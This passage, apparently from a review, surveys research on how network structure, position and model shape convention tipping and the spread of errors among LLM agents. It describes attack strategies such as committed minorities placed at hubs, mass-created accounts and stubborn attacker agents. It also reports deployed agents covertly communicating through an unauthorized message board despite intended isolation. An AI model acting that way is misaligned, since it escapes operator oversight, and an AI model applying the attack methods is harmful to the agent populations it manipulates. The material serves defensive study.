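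| Llama | Preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, conventions were easier to overturn when agents had fixed links than when the population was well mixed, and the network with four links per agent was the most vulnerable. The same was true of QwQ when the agents had settled on a word other than the one they preferred. Testing a Phi-4 convention in a well-mixed population would make it look more than twice as secure as it is on the four-link network.

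For Llama, the order was reversed when the settled word was the one it preferred. The critical mass was 23.7% in a well-mixed population and 30.7% with four links per agent, so a well-mixed test would underestimate the size of the minority needed to overturn the convention. The cause is unknown, but agreement between neighbours may protect Llama's conventions more than those of the other models, since Llama is also the model that needed lasting partners to agree on "young" and "old".

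When the other word was the settled convention, the network made no clear difference to Llama because those conventions were so weak. For six of the nine word pairs in the comparison, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention. For two other pairs, the convention on one of the words usually collapsed without any committed agents. For QwQ's preferred words, the networks differed, but not in the usual order.

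Networks made conventions fragile in five of the eight combinations of model and direction, so this is not a general rule. However, a minority placed at hubs never needed to be larger than one placed at random.

### Sixteen agents and the length of memory

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran a naming game on eight networks of 16 agents, using live calls to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents chose among ten letters and had a memory of two, five or ten meetings. Each network had 18 runs at each memory length, for a total of 432. No agents were committed to a particular letter, so the experiment measures how conventions form rather than how they are overturned.

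Longer memory left more letters in use at the end of a run. So did the networks they call centralized, which have tight local clusters. Memory also changed how many meetings a population needed before the number of letters in use stopped falling:

| Network | Memory of two | Memory of five | Memory of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 | 482 | 615 |
| Centralized | 926 | 284 | 190 |

On centralized networks, a longer memory made populations settle sooner, but often on several letters at once. Agents in a cluster keep meeting the same partners, and a long record of local successes makes them less likely to switch. On decentralized networks, agents encounter more conflicting choices, and a long memory means they remember old conflicts for longer.

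Partners can therefore match most of the time even when the population is divided. With a memory of ten, 89.1% of late meetings matched on centralized networks and 85.2% on decentralized ones, yet the centralized networks had more letters in use. An operator who checked only whether pairs of agents worked well together could miss the division.

On all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network matched less often than the others. They receive conflicting choices from each side, and a longer memory widens the gap. One of these connecting positions might therefore be a good place for a committed agent, which ignores conflicting choices, but this experiment did not test one there.

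Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted how many different letters were used in the last 50 meetings, so even one stray choice could raise the count. They also replayed 240 decisions with other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini 95.4% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%. This agreement is stronger evidence about individual decisions than about whole populations, since small differences between agents' choices can decide which convention wins.

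All the critical masses measured on networks come from agents that remember five meetings. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to people, a longer memory raises the critical mass. If the same holds for language models, agents with longer memories would be harder to convert, but they might also be less likely to share one convention.

### Would an attacker find the same positions?

The simulated networks of 10,000 agents have hubs, so they resemble a deployed population more than a well-mixed group or a network of 16 agents does. But their links are otherwise random and work equally well in both directions.

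#### Communities

Randomly linked networks have no communities where a second convention could survive. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran the classic naming game, without language models, on a friendship network of 1,127 school students. After 10,000 rounds, 10% of runs had settled on one word, 35% had two words and 55% had three. A comparison network with the same average number of links and the same clustering, but no communities, always reached agreement. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the surviving words followed divisions by school and race.

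The researchers then committed some students to one of three surviving words. Committing the roughly 1% of students with the most friends was enough to bring everyone to that word. Choosing students close to the community that already used the word was the second most effective method, and both methods beat choosing at random. Choosing students on the paths between communities also beat random choice, but was less effective than choosing those with the most friends.

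This 1% is not comparable with the 2.6% for hubs on the most unequal network, because the committed students had a whole community on their side from the start, while a minority attacking a settled convention starts without outside support. The students' network also had no real hubs, since nobody had more than 33 friends.

Communities within a network could make an attack easier or harder. In the network of two 50-agent groups joined by one bridge, a minority that needed 16% of a group could convert one group with eight agents. Converting the whole population would then depend on that bridge. An attacker who only wants to stop two teams from understanding each other could succeed by converting one of them.

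#### One-way links

A committed agent never changes its mind, so what it reads makes no difference, and its influence depends only on how many agents read its messages. If links run one way, the best position is therefore one with many readers. An account that reads thousands of others but has few readers is no better than an ordinary one.

The classic naming game has a similar asymmetry. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* compares a version in which hubs mostly speak with one in which they mostly listen. Hubs that mostly speak spread their words to more of the network and hold on to them more firmly. On Moltbook, where popular authors and prolific commenters are mostly different accounts, ranking accounts by total links would put many of the wrong ones at the top.

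A hub's advantage also depends on how many meetings it can hold. In the simulations, the best-connected agents hold over twelve times as many meetings as the least-connected. If every agent were limited to the same number, 260 hubs would supply 2.6% of the meetings instead of 16%, and would probably be too few to overturn the convention. This limit does not apply to public posts.

#### Getting into position

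The researchers could place committed agents wherever they liked, but an attacker would have to take over existing hubs or attract as many contacts as the hubs have. Creating new accounts may be much easier. Li reported that a simple loop could register agents on Moltbook with no rate limit. If an attacker added about 1,900 accounts to a population of 10,000, the new accounts would make up 16% of the total. The attacker could use them instead of the 260 hubs if they gained as many links as everyone else, but they would have no effect if nobody read them.

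To defend a settled convention, an operator would therefore need to protect hubs and also limit the share of the population's interactions that come from new accounts.

#### Fixed policies and older models

The policies come from models that are well behind the current ones, and critical mass varies widely among the four models, so there is no reason to expect a median of 2.6% for a newer model. The advantage of hubs is more likely to carry over, because it held for all four models and comes mainly from the number of meetings hubs have.

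The policies also rely on a record of what an agent's partners chose but not who they were, although a deployed agent could notice both. An agent that recognized its partners could use the new word with the partner that always uses it and the old word with everyone else. It could also report that partner to an operator. Either response would make a small minority less effective.

On the other hand, attackers may have options that a test with two words excludes. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass needed to replace one word with another, among eight words for emotions, in large well-mixed populations. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible when the committed agents first moved the population to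 a third word and then promoted the one they wanted.

Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word were such shortcuts, needing fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. But an attacker needs only one shortcut, and a convention that is hard to replace with the obvious alternative may be easier to replace with another. The experiment did not use networks with hubs, so the effect of combining a well-connected position with a shortcut is unknown.

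#### Does the number of contacts matter in a game for two?

Baumann and Starnini found that agents with many contacts reposted a message in response to a smaller share of those contacts. They therefore object to applying responses measured in well-mixed groups to every agent on a network. If the number of partners also affected how agents respond in the naming game, one policy could not describe both an agent with four partners and an agent with 100.

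The objection does not apply to the game as Passaro and colleagues simulated it. They assume that the network does not affect the agents' policies, which is true by design because each agent sees up to five past meetings but not its number of partners. The human players did not see this number either, and when Centola and Baronchelli surveyed them, their guesses about it did not differ significantly between networks.

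An agent's number of links still affects what its record contains. A record of five meetings covers less than half a round for a typical hub and about five rounds for an agent with four or five links. A hub's record therefore mostly contains recent choices by different partners, while the record of an agent with few links is older and often includes the same partner twice. The simulation reproduces these differences without a separate policy for hubs.

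The objection does apply to agents that see several contacts at once, such as agents reading a feed or a count of how many others use a format. Meeting in groups could also change the result. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites an extension of the naming game in which critical mass depends on how the groups are structured. Researchers would have to measure how agents that choose a convention after reading a feed respond to different numbers of contacts before they could estimate how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention.

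## Do shared errors follow the wiring or the model?

Agents that agree on a factual claim can still be wrong, unlike agents that agree on which of two words to use. A false belief can start with one agent and spread through messages, or all the agents can hold it from the start because they run on the same model. Dhayalkar (2026) argues in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* that the model and the wording of messages determine the outcome. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Position*, that the interaction network determines whether a group of agents is safe, and that the model affects only how severe the problem is.

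### Averaging opinions

The simplest theory of how opinions combine is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent holds a number, such as its confidence that a claim is true. In every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own number and its contacts':

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If the network is connected and agents give some weight to their own opinion, their opinions all converge to the same number.

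Suppose five agents form a star, and each gives equal weight to its own belief and to that of every contact, so the centre averages five beliefs and each outer agent averages two. The centre starts certain that a false claim is true (1), and the others start certain that it is false (0).

| Round | Centre | Each outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
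| Eventually | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The final figure is 5/13, so the centre has 38% of the influence and each outer agent has 2/13, or 15%. Five times the centre's number plus twice each outer agent's number gives the same total in every round. That total starts at 5 and equals 13x once everyone holds the same number x, so x is 5/13. In an all-to-all group of five, everyone averages the same five numbers, so they agree after one round and each agent has 20% of the influence.

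The centre's advantage grows with the population. In a star of 100 agents, the centre has 100/298 of the influence, or 34%, compared with 1% for any agent in an all-to-all group. But the shares always add up to 100%, so an error that starts with a randomly chosen agent has an average share of 20% in the five-agent star, the same as in the all-to-all group. If all five agents start with the same error, averaging leaves it unchanged on any network.

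The network also determines how long agreement takes. In the network of two 50-agent groups joined by one bridge, a difference of opinion between the groups takes about 900 rounds to halve. Theorists often describe this effect with a number called the algebraic connectivity, which is zero if the network is in separate pieces and higher for networks that are harder to split. It is 1 for the five-agent star and 5 for the all-to-all group.

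### One stubborn agent in a team

In the DeGroot model, an agent that gives all the weight to its own opinion eventually converts everyone else, wherever it sits in a connected network. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use an extension called the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which the other agents stay partly attached to the beliefs they started with. If a stubborn attacker occupies the centre of a star, an outer agent settles at

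(1 − ψ)s + ψa

where s is the agent's initial belief, a is the attacker's, and ψ is the weight that contacts have in the agent's final belief.

In a team of six where ψ is 0.5 and agents trust all their contacts equally, the attacker's belief makes up 58% of the team's final average if the attacker is at the centre of a star, 31% in an all-to-all team, and 23% if the attacker is at an outer position in a star. As the population grows, this share approaches ψ for an attacker at the centre and zero in the other two cases. Agents that are more attached to their initial beliefs have a lower ψ, which limits the attacker's influence but also makes it harder for the team to agree.

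Abedini and colleagues tested this with six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Teams answered 100 common-sense questions and 100 about which software tool suits a task. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. For the questions that the team got right without an attacker, the researchers counted how many of the agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In teams of six, 65% did so when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 33% when all the agents were connected to each other, and 24% when the attacker was in an outer position of the star.

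In these figures, an attacker's success rate depends heavily on its position, but the average across positions hardly depends on the network's overall shape. In a six-agent star, the attacker succeeds 65% of the time from the centre and 24% of the time from each of the other five positions. The average is (65% + 5 × 24%)/6, or 31%, which is close to the 33% for the all-to-all team.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also described the discussions well, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the type of question. The agents were exchanging arguments rather than calculating averages, and the researchers fitted the model's weights afterwards. When they fitted the weights without the last three rounds and then predicted those rounds, the model accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

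### Do fewer links contain an error?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sparser networks were more resistant to errors. They gave multiple-choice questions to teams of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles. For 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong. They started with every agent linked to every other and removed links at random until only a chain was left, which reduced their measure of damage by up to 19%.

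That figure is not a fall in the error rate. The measure for each question is

(1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ / √dᵢ

where N is the number of agents, cᵢ is 1 if an error by agent i spoils the final answer and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the agent's number of links. Dividing by √dᵢ gives well-connected agents less weight. Every agent in the full network has five links and a weight of 0.45, while agents in the chain have one or two links and a weight of at least 0.71. For the measure to be 19% lower in the chain, errors there must have spoiled the final answer no more than about half as often as in the full network. The 19% therefore understates the protection that the chain gave.

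Sparse networks also limited the spread of good information. The researchers took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and put the right answer in one agent's prompt. By the same measure, the right answer's influence was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain. Teams with a moderate number of links answered the most questions correctly.

Chataigner and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with chains and cycles generally the most affected and densely linked teams the least. Their five-agent teams made yes-or-no predictions about whether a person had a high income, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a yes for men and a no for women, along with an openly sexist justification. When they replaced the fourth agent's answer in a chain running on Gemma-4-26B, the fifth agent changed its decision in 30% of cases. In the fully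 connected and mesh teams, few decisions changed until the researchers replaced four of the five answers. Even then, agents running on Qwen3-8B changed only 12% of their decisions in fully connected teams and 10% in mesh teams.

The two designs differ in ways that could produce opposite results. Each agent in Chataigner and colleagues' chain reads only the agent before it, so the only opinion it reads may be the biased one. In the fully connected team, each agent makes its own decision before reading four others, and the majority decides. The researchers also averaged differently. Shen and colleagues counted damage to the team's final answer from an error at any position, while Chataigner and colleagues averaged over the later decisions that the inserted answer could reach. The models were different too, so the two results do not give a general rule about whether to add or remove links.

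The network influenced how many decisions changed after a sexist answer was inserted, but the model also affected whether bias increased or decreased. Agents running on Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the bias. In chains and cycles, agents running on Gemma-4-26B moved away from it, and those running on Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in no consistent direction.

The effect of the network also depends on the model when teams comply with harmful requests from a user, a failure that does not require an error to spread between agents. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured how often teams completed such requests. On tasks in a web browser, teams running on GPT-4o completed 31% of the requests in a star, 16% in a chain and 7% in a mesh. On coding tasks, the chain had the highest rate, at 42.5%. On browser tasks, teams running on Llama 70B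 completed 36% in a mesh, 35% in a star and 26% in a chain. Teams running on GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser requests on any network, so the choice of network could make little difference.

### Drifting into a false belief

Dhayalkar measured how agents revise their beliefs in ordinary exchanges, whereas most of these team experiments put an error into one agent and follow it. The study used eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test gave a model a conversation in which it appeared to have already stated a level of confidence, such as 35%, in a claim. Another participant then gave a figure, and the model stated its confidence again. The 45 claims included facts, open questions and common myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains.

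Each model took 8,820 tests, covering every combination of 45 claims, seven starting figures, seven figures from the other participant and four wordings of the message. In another 315 tests per model, there was no other participant and the model was simply asked to reconsider. The total for all eight models was 73,080 tests.

In the DeGroot model, the revised figure must lie between the agent's own figure and the other participant's. Depending on the language model, 22% to 68% of revised figures fell outside that range. When the two figures were at least 30 points apart, the agent moved away from the other participant's figure in 5% to 24% of tests. Such a move would require a negative weight on the other participant's figure, which the DeGroot model does not allow.

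Much of this may reflect the model's own opinion of the claim rather than a reaction to the other participant. The experimenter chose the figure that the model had supposedly given earlier, so a model that appeared to have given a myth 65% might lower its figure whatever it heard next. The models did change their figures when they were only asked to reconsider. When Dhayalkar counted only the revisions that left the range in the direction opposite to this drift, the share fell from 41% to 4% for Llama 3.1 and from 68% to 38% for the smallest model. Many agents behaved as if they had averaged their model's own opinion with their supposed earlier figure and the other participant's.

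#### A small bias, repeated

A slight tendency to move in one direction can add up over many exchanges. If each exchange shifts a population's average belief by b, and b is positive, then after T exchanges per agent the average is

m(T) = min{1, m(0) + Tb}

Suppose the average belief in a false claim starts at 0.3 and b is 0.002. The average reaches 0.5 after 100 exchanges and 1 after 350. A population that starts at 0.7 reaches 1 after 150 exchanges. The starting belief affects only how long the average takes to reach 1, and the network does not appear in the formula.

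The formula assumes that the bias stays the same whatever the agents currently believe, which doesn't fit all the measurements. For Qwen2.5-7B, exchanges about false claims lowered the average belief by 0.025, so the formula predicts that the population will reject them. But in Dhayalkar's live groups of 12 agents, the average belief in false claims was 0.73 after eight rounds. The groups discussed only two of the 15 myths, which may explain part of the mismatch. The bias could also depend on the current belief, pushing a low average up and a high one down until the average settles in between.

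Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a pull of this kind. They had groups of 30 agents post messages about climate change, vaccines and gun control on random networks, some with hubs and some with communities. They scored each message from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour) and fitted the rule

next opinion = λₛ × own opinion + λₙ × contacts' average + λ₀ × initial opinion + λᵦ × b

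where the four weights add up to 1 and b is an opinion that all the agents share. Without b, the rule predicted the group's average opinion poorly. Including b reduced the error by up to 88%.

The pull was strong in all three model families tested, with a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. The weight on initial opinions never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly stated the agents' assigned positions. Giving every link its own weight hardly improved the predictions, so a few numbers measured on one network worked nearly as well as detailed information about who influenced whom. The researchers caution that b may reflect their prompts and scoring method as well as the model's own opinion.

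#### Ten thousand simulated agents

To study larger populations, Dhayalkar turned the measurements into an updating rule for each model and applied it to 10,000 simulated agents for 30 rounds, without running any language models. Each agent read one random contact per round. The simulations covered 27 networks, three starting averages, and populations in which up to 10% of agents never changed their minds.

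For four of the eight models, most populations ended up believing the false claims. Algebraic connectivity and the average number of links explained none of the variation in the final average belief. The wording of messages mattered much more. With the same networks and starting beliefs, the final average belief for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.30 when agents sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

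The live groups of 12 gave a similar result. They used all-to-all, ring, star and small-world networks (rings with a few long-range links). Changing the network moved a model's final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Larger models were not always better at resisting false claims, since populations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen accepted them and those of the 3-billion-parameter version rejected them.

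This is good evidence that rewiring a population will seldom correct an error its model already tends to make, but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't matter in general. In the DeGroot model, algebraic connectivity predicts how fast agents agree, not what they agree on. In the kinds of network that Dhayalkar simulated, unlike in a star, no single agent has a large share of the links. If 10,000 agents on such a network started with randomly scattered opinions and simply averaged them, the overall average would hardly move. The DeGroot model would therefore also predict that connectivity has almost no effect on that average.

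The small effect of starting beliefs does contradict the classical theory. Under simple averaging, raising the average starting belief by 0.1 would raise the average final belief by 0.1, but for three of the eight models it made practically no difference.

Algebraic connectivity also gives the whole network a single score, which doesn't reflect differences between positions. The five-agent star has the same score whether an error starts at the centre or at the edge, although the central agent has 2.5 times as much influence as an outer one. Dhayalkar varied how many agents never changed their minds but not their positions in the network, so the simulations do not test the advantage that hubs had in overturning conventions.

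### The order in which agents speak

Bajaj and colleagues argue the opposite, based on 5,760 invented loan applications. Four agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, considered each application in sequence. Each read everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders with two Llama models and eight orders with a Qwen model. In a separate design, the four agents made recommendations independently and a fifth agent, the judge, combined them.

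| Model | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Average over orders | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.4% | 95.4% | 80.8% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 71.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 71.5% | 93.0% | 80.7% | not given |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text also gives narrower ranges, including one of 14 points for the large models.

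Changing the order alone moved the small model's approval rate by 59 points, while the average over all orders was nearly the same for the three models. A company that tested only one order could therefore get a very misleading result. Changing the model also mattered, moving the approval rate by at least 35 points under one order. The small Llama approved 36.4% of loans under that order, while the large Llama approved at least 71.5% under every order.

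Bajaj and colleagues count the order of the roles as part of the topology. If topology means only the pattern of links, all 24 orders have the same topology and differ only in which agent holds which position. Switching from a sequence to independent decisions with a judge does change the links. This switch raised the small model's approval rate by about 17 points over the average for sequences and lowered the large Llama's by 1.4 points.

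The paper also argues that larger models make these problems worse. In the large models, agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents almost never corrected earlier ones. The agents may often have agreed independently, but some of the agreement must have been deference, because their order affected the results. By one measure, though, the effect of order shrank as models grew. The range of approval rates was only about 21 points for the large models, a little over a third of the range for the small one.

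The experiment does not establish two parts of the paper's thesis. The researchers did not vary the models' safety training, so they cannot show that better alignment would not help. And an approval rate does not measure safety, because it does not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

### Position, network and model compared

Much of the disagreement comes from treating an agent's position in the network and the network's shape as the same thing. The table separates the two and gives the largest change shown in each study's published figures.

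| Study | Outcome | Change of network | Change of position | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Correct agents that turn wrong | 2 points, with the attacker placed at random | 41 points | not given |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Loans approved | 17 points, averaged over orders | 59 points | at least 35 points |
| Dhayalkar, live groups | Belief in false claims | 11 points | not tested | 82 points |
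| Hagag and colleagues, browser tasks | Harmful requests completed | 25 points, when agents shared a memory | not tested | 44 points, when agents shared a memory |

The rows measure different outcomes, so their effect sizes cannot be compared. Within each row, changing the network made less difference than changing the model or the agents' positions, where the study tested these. No row measures the speed of agreement, on which the network should have its clearest effect according to classical theory.

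Dhayalkar's results therefore suggest that if the model itself is biased towards a false belief, so that all agents share the error, the population will probably adopt that belief on any of the usual networks. The results of Abedini and colleagues suggest that an error introduced by one agent does far more damage when that agent is at the centre of a star. Bajaj and colleagues show that the order of different roles can change a decision even when no agent introduces an error. These findings are compatible, but they don't justify concluding either that topology doesn't matter or that the model doesn't matter.

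The model also determines how much position matters. In Probine and colleagues' rule, an outer agent that reads only a stubborn hub would give the hub a share of

ψ = λₙ / (λₙ + λ₀ + λᵦ)

in its final opinion. On gun control, the fitted weights for Gemma 3 are 0.165 for contacts, 0.002 for the initial opinion and 0.172 for the shared opinion, so the hub's share would be 49%. For Llama 3.1 the weights are 0.004, 0.038 and 0.289, and the share would be about 1%. The same hub in the same star could hold half of each outer agent's opinion with one model and almost none with the other. This is an extrapolation, because Probine and colleagues studied ordinary discussions without an attacker, and an agent with instructions to persuade might have more influence.

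## How closely can an experiment reproduce a deployed network?

Deployed agents may choose their own partners and affect one another through channels nobody planned. A network the researcher draws in advance leaves out both possibilities.

### When agents choose their partners

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, grew networks of 100 agents, starting from four agents with no links. Each agent held part of the evidence needed to answer a question. At each of 100 steps, a program proposed one or more pairs of agents. One agent in each pair wrote a paragraph arguing for working together, and the other accepted or refused. An agent that accepted also decided how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning to allow. The resulting networks were heavy-tailed.

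The agents' choices are only part of the reason. The program proposed more partners of whichever type of agent already had the most communication. Early agents also had longer to collect links. If each new agent linked to one earlier agent at random, the first of 100 agents would have about five links on average and the last would have one. Zhang and Krishnamurthy compared their networks with a random network that does not grow, so the comparison does not separate the agents' choices from these two effects. Rerunning the program with random acceptances would separate them.

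When two models from the same family competed, agents running on the stronger one usually became more influential in the network. But agents with the role of "explainer" became more influential than "verifiers", even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model.

The researchers then froze the networks and let false claims spread for five rounds, using 50 questions. They report that claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the population, while claims from agents at the edge often stayed contained. They give no figures for this in the text, and according to its caption, the graph they cite compares networks with reliable and unreliable central agents instead. The direction of the effect fits the experiments on drawn networks, but its size is unclear.

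#### The same world, ten times

A single run cannot show whether a network is typical, so Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 700 hours in total (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 2026). The agents had personas and memories but no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. Two agents counted as being in contact during an hour if one messaged or mentioned the other, or read something the other had written.

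The ten networks were similar. Modularity averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and reciprocity in direct messages averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Of 37 measures, 32 passed the researchers' test of stability. The test is lenient, allowing a standard deviation of up to 71% of the mean, but most measures varied much less. The five that failed included measures of whether agents preferred partners similar to themselves.

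Changing the model or the personas made far more difference than repeating the run. The table counts the partners an agent stayed in contact with for at least seven hours in a row.

| Model and personas | Worlds | Lasting partners, out of 49 | Share of lasting contact with the closest partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, standard personas | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout, standard personas | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
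| GLM-4.5-Air, standard personas | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, standard personas | 1 | 39 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5, personas based on survey answers | 5 | 13 | 25% |

If an experimenter put Gemini agents on a copy of the Llama agents' network, each agent would have about a fifteenth of the lasting partners it would have chosen. How agents choose partners may also matter. Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* describes a study that asked agents whom they would like to connect with, and Gemini produced the most fragmented networks of the four model families. But in the table, where they met through conversation, Gemini agents produced the densest network. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemini, so the difference in method is only one possible explanation.

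The networks also changed during each run. Almost all agents were in contact in the first hours, but most pairs soon stopped talking. In a typical hour, 56.5% of the pairs in short-term contact fell silent, and only 1.4% of silent pairs resumed contact. Many of the links recorded in the first hour would have been inactive by the third day.

### Links that nobody drew

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, so a diagram of the intended network would have shown no links between them. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

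Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, not counting files. The board resembled an all-to-all network in that any agent on it could read everything, but about 24,800 messages addressed particular agents, and about 19,500 involved mailboxes that agents had set up for themselves or for a topic.

The network of assignments between agents had clear hubs. One agent sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. The assignment network was therefore not close to all-to-all, even though almost every agent could read almost every other agent on the same board.

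A researcher could easily mistake independent invention for spread, as the history of the mailboxes shows. One agent created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the board too crowded and had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that. Around 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so it is not surprising that two of them solved the same problem in the same way. A count of mailboxes over time would combine inventions and copies, and METR could tell them apart only because it had the agents' reasoning.

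Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. No one could have predicted this from the pattern of messages.

### A test on a recorded network

Suppose an operator wants to know how far a false notice about a data source would spread among its agents. A test could go as follows:

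1. Choose the kind of link that could carry the failure.
2. Record those links with their direction and time.
3. Estimate how many links and agents are missing.
4. Measure how agents respond at the numbers of contacts they really have.
5. Simulate the failure on the recorded network.
6. Repeat the simulation on networks that keep each agent's degree but shuffle its partners.
7. Start the failure at hubs, at random agents and at the edge.
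8. Compare the results with those for a well-mixed population.

Separate studies have carried out most of these steps, but apparently nobody has carried out all of them on one deployed population.

#### Recording the links

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and change. This definition is useful for finding links but too broad for testing a particular failure. For the false notice, the relevant links run from its author to every agent that reads it. For a delay, they run from an agent to those waiting for its results. For an outage of a shared model, the relevant network is the dependency network.

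The record should include what agents read as well as what they write. Alisch and colleagues could count reading as contact because they ran the platform, whereas Moltbook's public data show only who commented. The record should also include times, because an agent cannot pass on a notice before receiving it. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had only approximate start and end times, so METR reconstructed the time of each action and checked its method against 20 exact times.

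METR also estimated how much activity was missing from its records. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, but that gaps in those transcripts reduced the activity it could see to a little over 90%. Samples of this size give only rough estimates. If investigators trace 95 out of 100 messages, the true share of traceable messages could be from about 89% to 98%.

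Missing links make a network with hubs look safer than it is. Suppose the record includes each link with probability q, independently of the others. The estimated epidemic threshold is then

1 / (qR + 1 − q)

where R is the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree in the full network. In the earlier example of ten hubs among 1,000 agents, R is 28.75 and the true threshold by this formula is 0.035. If the record has only half the links, the estimate is 0.067. An operator would conclude that a false claim with a spreading rate of 0.05 should die out, when it could in fact persist. Anyone who knows q can solve the formula for R and correct the estimate. The correction is too small if popular agents lose more links than others, as they did in the Moltbook data.

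#### Measuring and simulating responses

The fourth step is necessary because agents' responses can depend on how many contacts they have. Baumann and Starnini's full measurement took about two million queries per post, but an operator could instead test agents with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 contacts. Testing every possible number of adopters among those contacts 200 times would take 51,600 queries. The operator would then have to estimate responses for the contact counts in between and check some of those estimates.

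An experiment's prompts should look like what agents see in deployment, whether that is a feed of separate messages or a running count. Agents that keep memories in deployment should also have them in the experiment.

The simulation then replays the recorded links in order, using the measured probabilities to decide whether each agent repeats the notice. It must be run many times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. An experimenter needs about 290 runs on each network to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between outbreak rates of 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten worlds, which were enough to estimate an average modularity, would be too few.

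#### Finding out which feature matters

The next comparisons show which features of the network produce a result. The 100-agent networks described at the start illustrate this simply. Suppose an agent adopts a claim only after two of its contacts have adopted it, and two agents hold the claim initially. In the two-group network, both are in the same group, and in the star, both are outer agents.

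| Network | Adopters on the original | With partners shuffled | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one bridge | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Star | 3 | 3 | 100 |

In the two-group network, shuffling replaces the single link between the groups with more than a thousand, and the claim reaches everyone. Each agent keeps the same number of links, so the division into groups must have stopped the claim from spreading further before. Shuffling doesn't change the star, because there is only one way to give the central agent 99 links and every other agent one. The difference between the star and the well-mixed population therefore comes entirely from how many links each agent has.

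Reshuffling partners before every meeting, as Passaro and colleagues did, would also show whether the result depends on lasting partnerships. If links have a direction, each version has to preserve in-degree and out-degree separately.

Comparisons without this control can mislead. In Alisch and colleagues' main experiment, 23 pairs of agents formed lasting contacts in at least four of the ten worlds, compared with 3.5 expected if every pair had been equally likely to do so. But sociable agents have more partners in every world, so some of their pairings will recur by chance. When the researchers shuffled partners but kept each agent's number of lasting contacts, the expected number rose to 12.2, so sociability explains almost half of the apparent excess. In ten worlds of Llama 4 Scout agents, no pair formed lasting contacts in at least four worlds, compared with 1.9 expected after shuffling.

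#### Placing the fault

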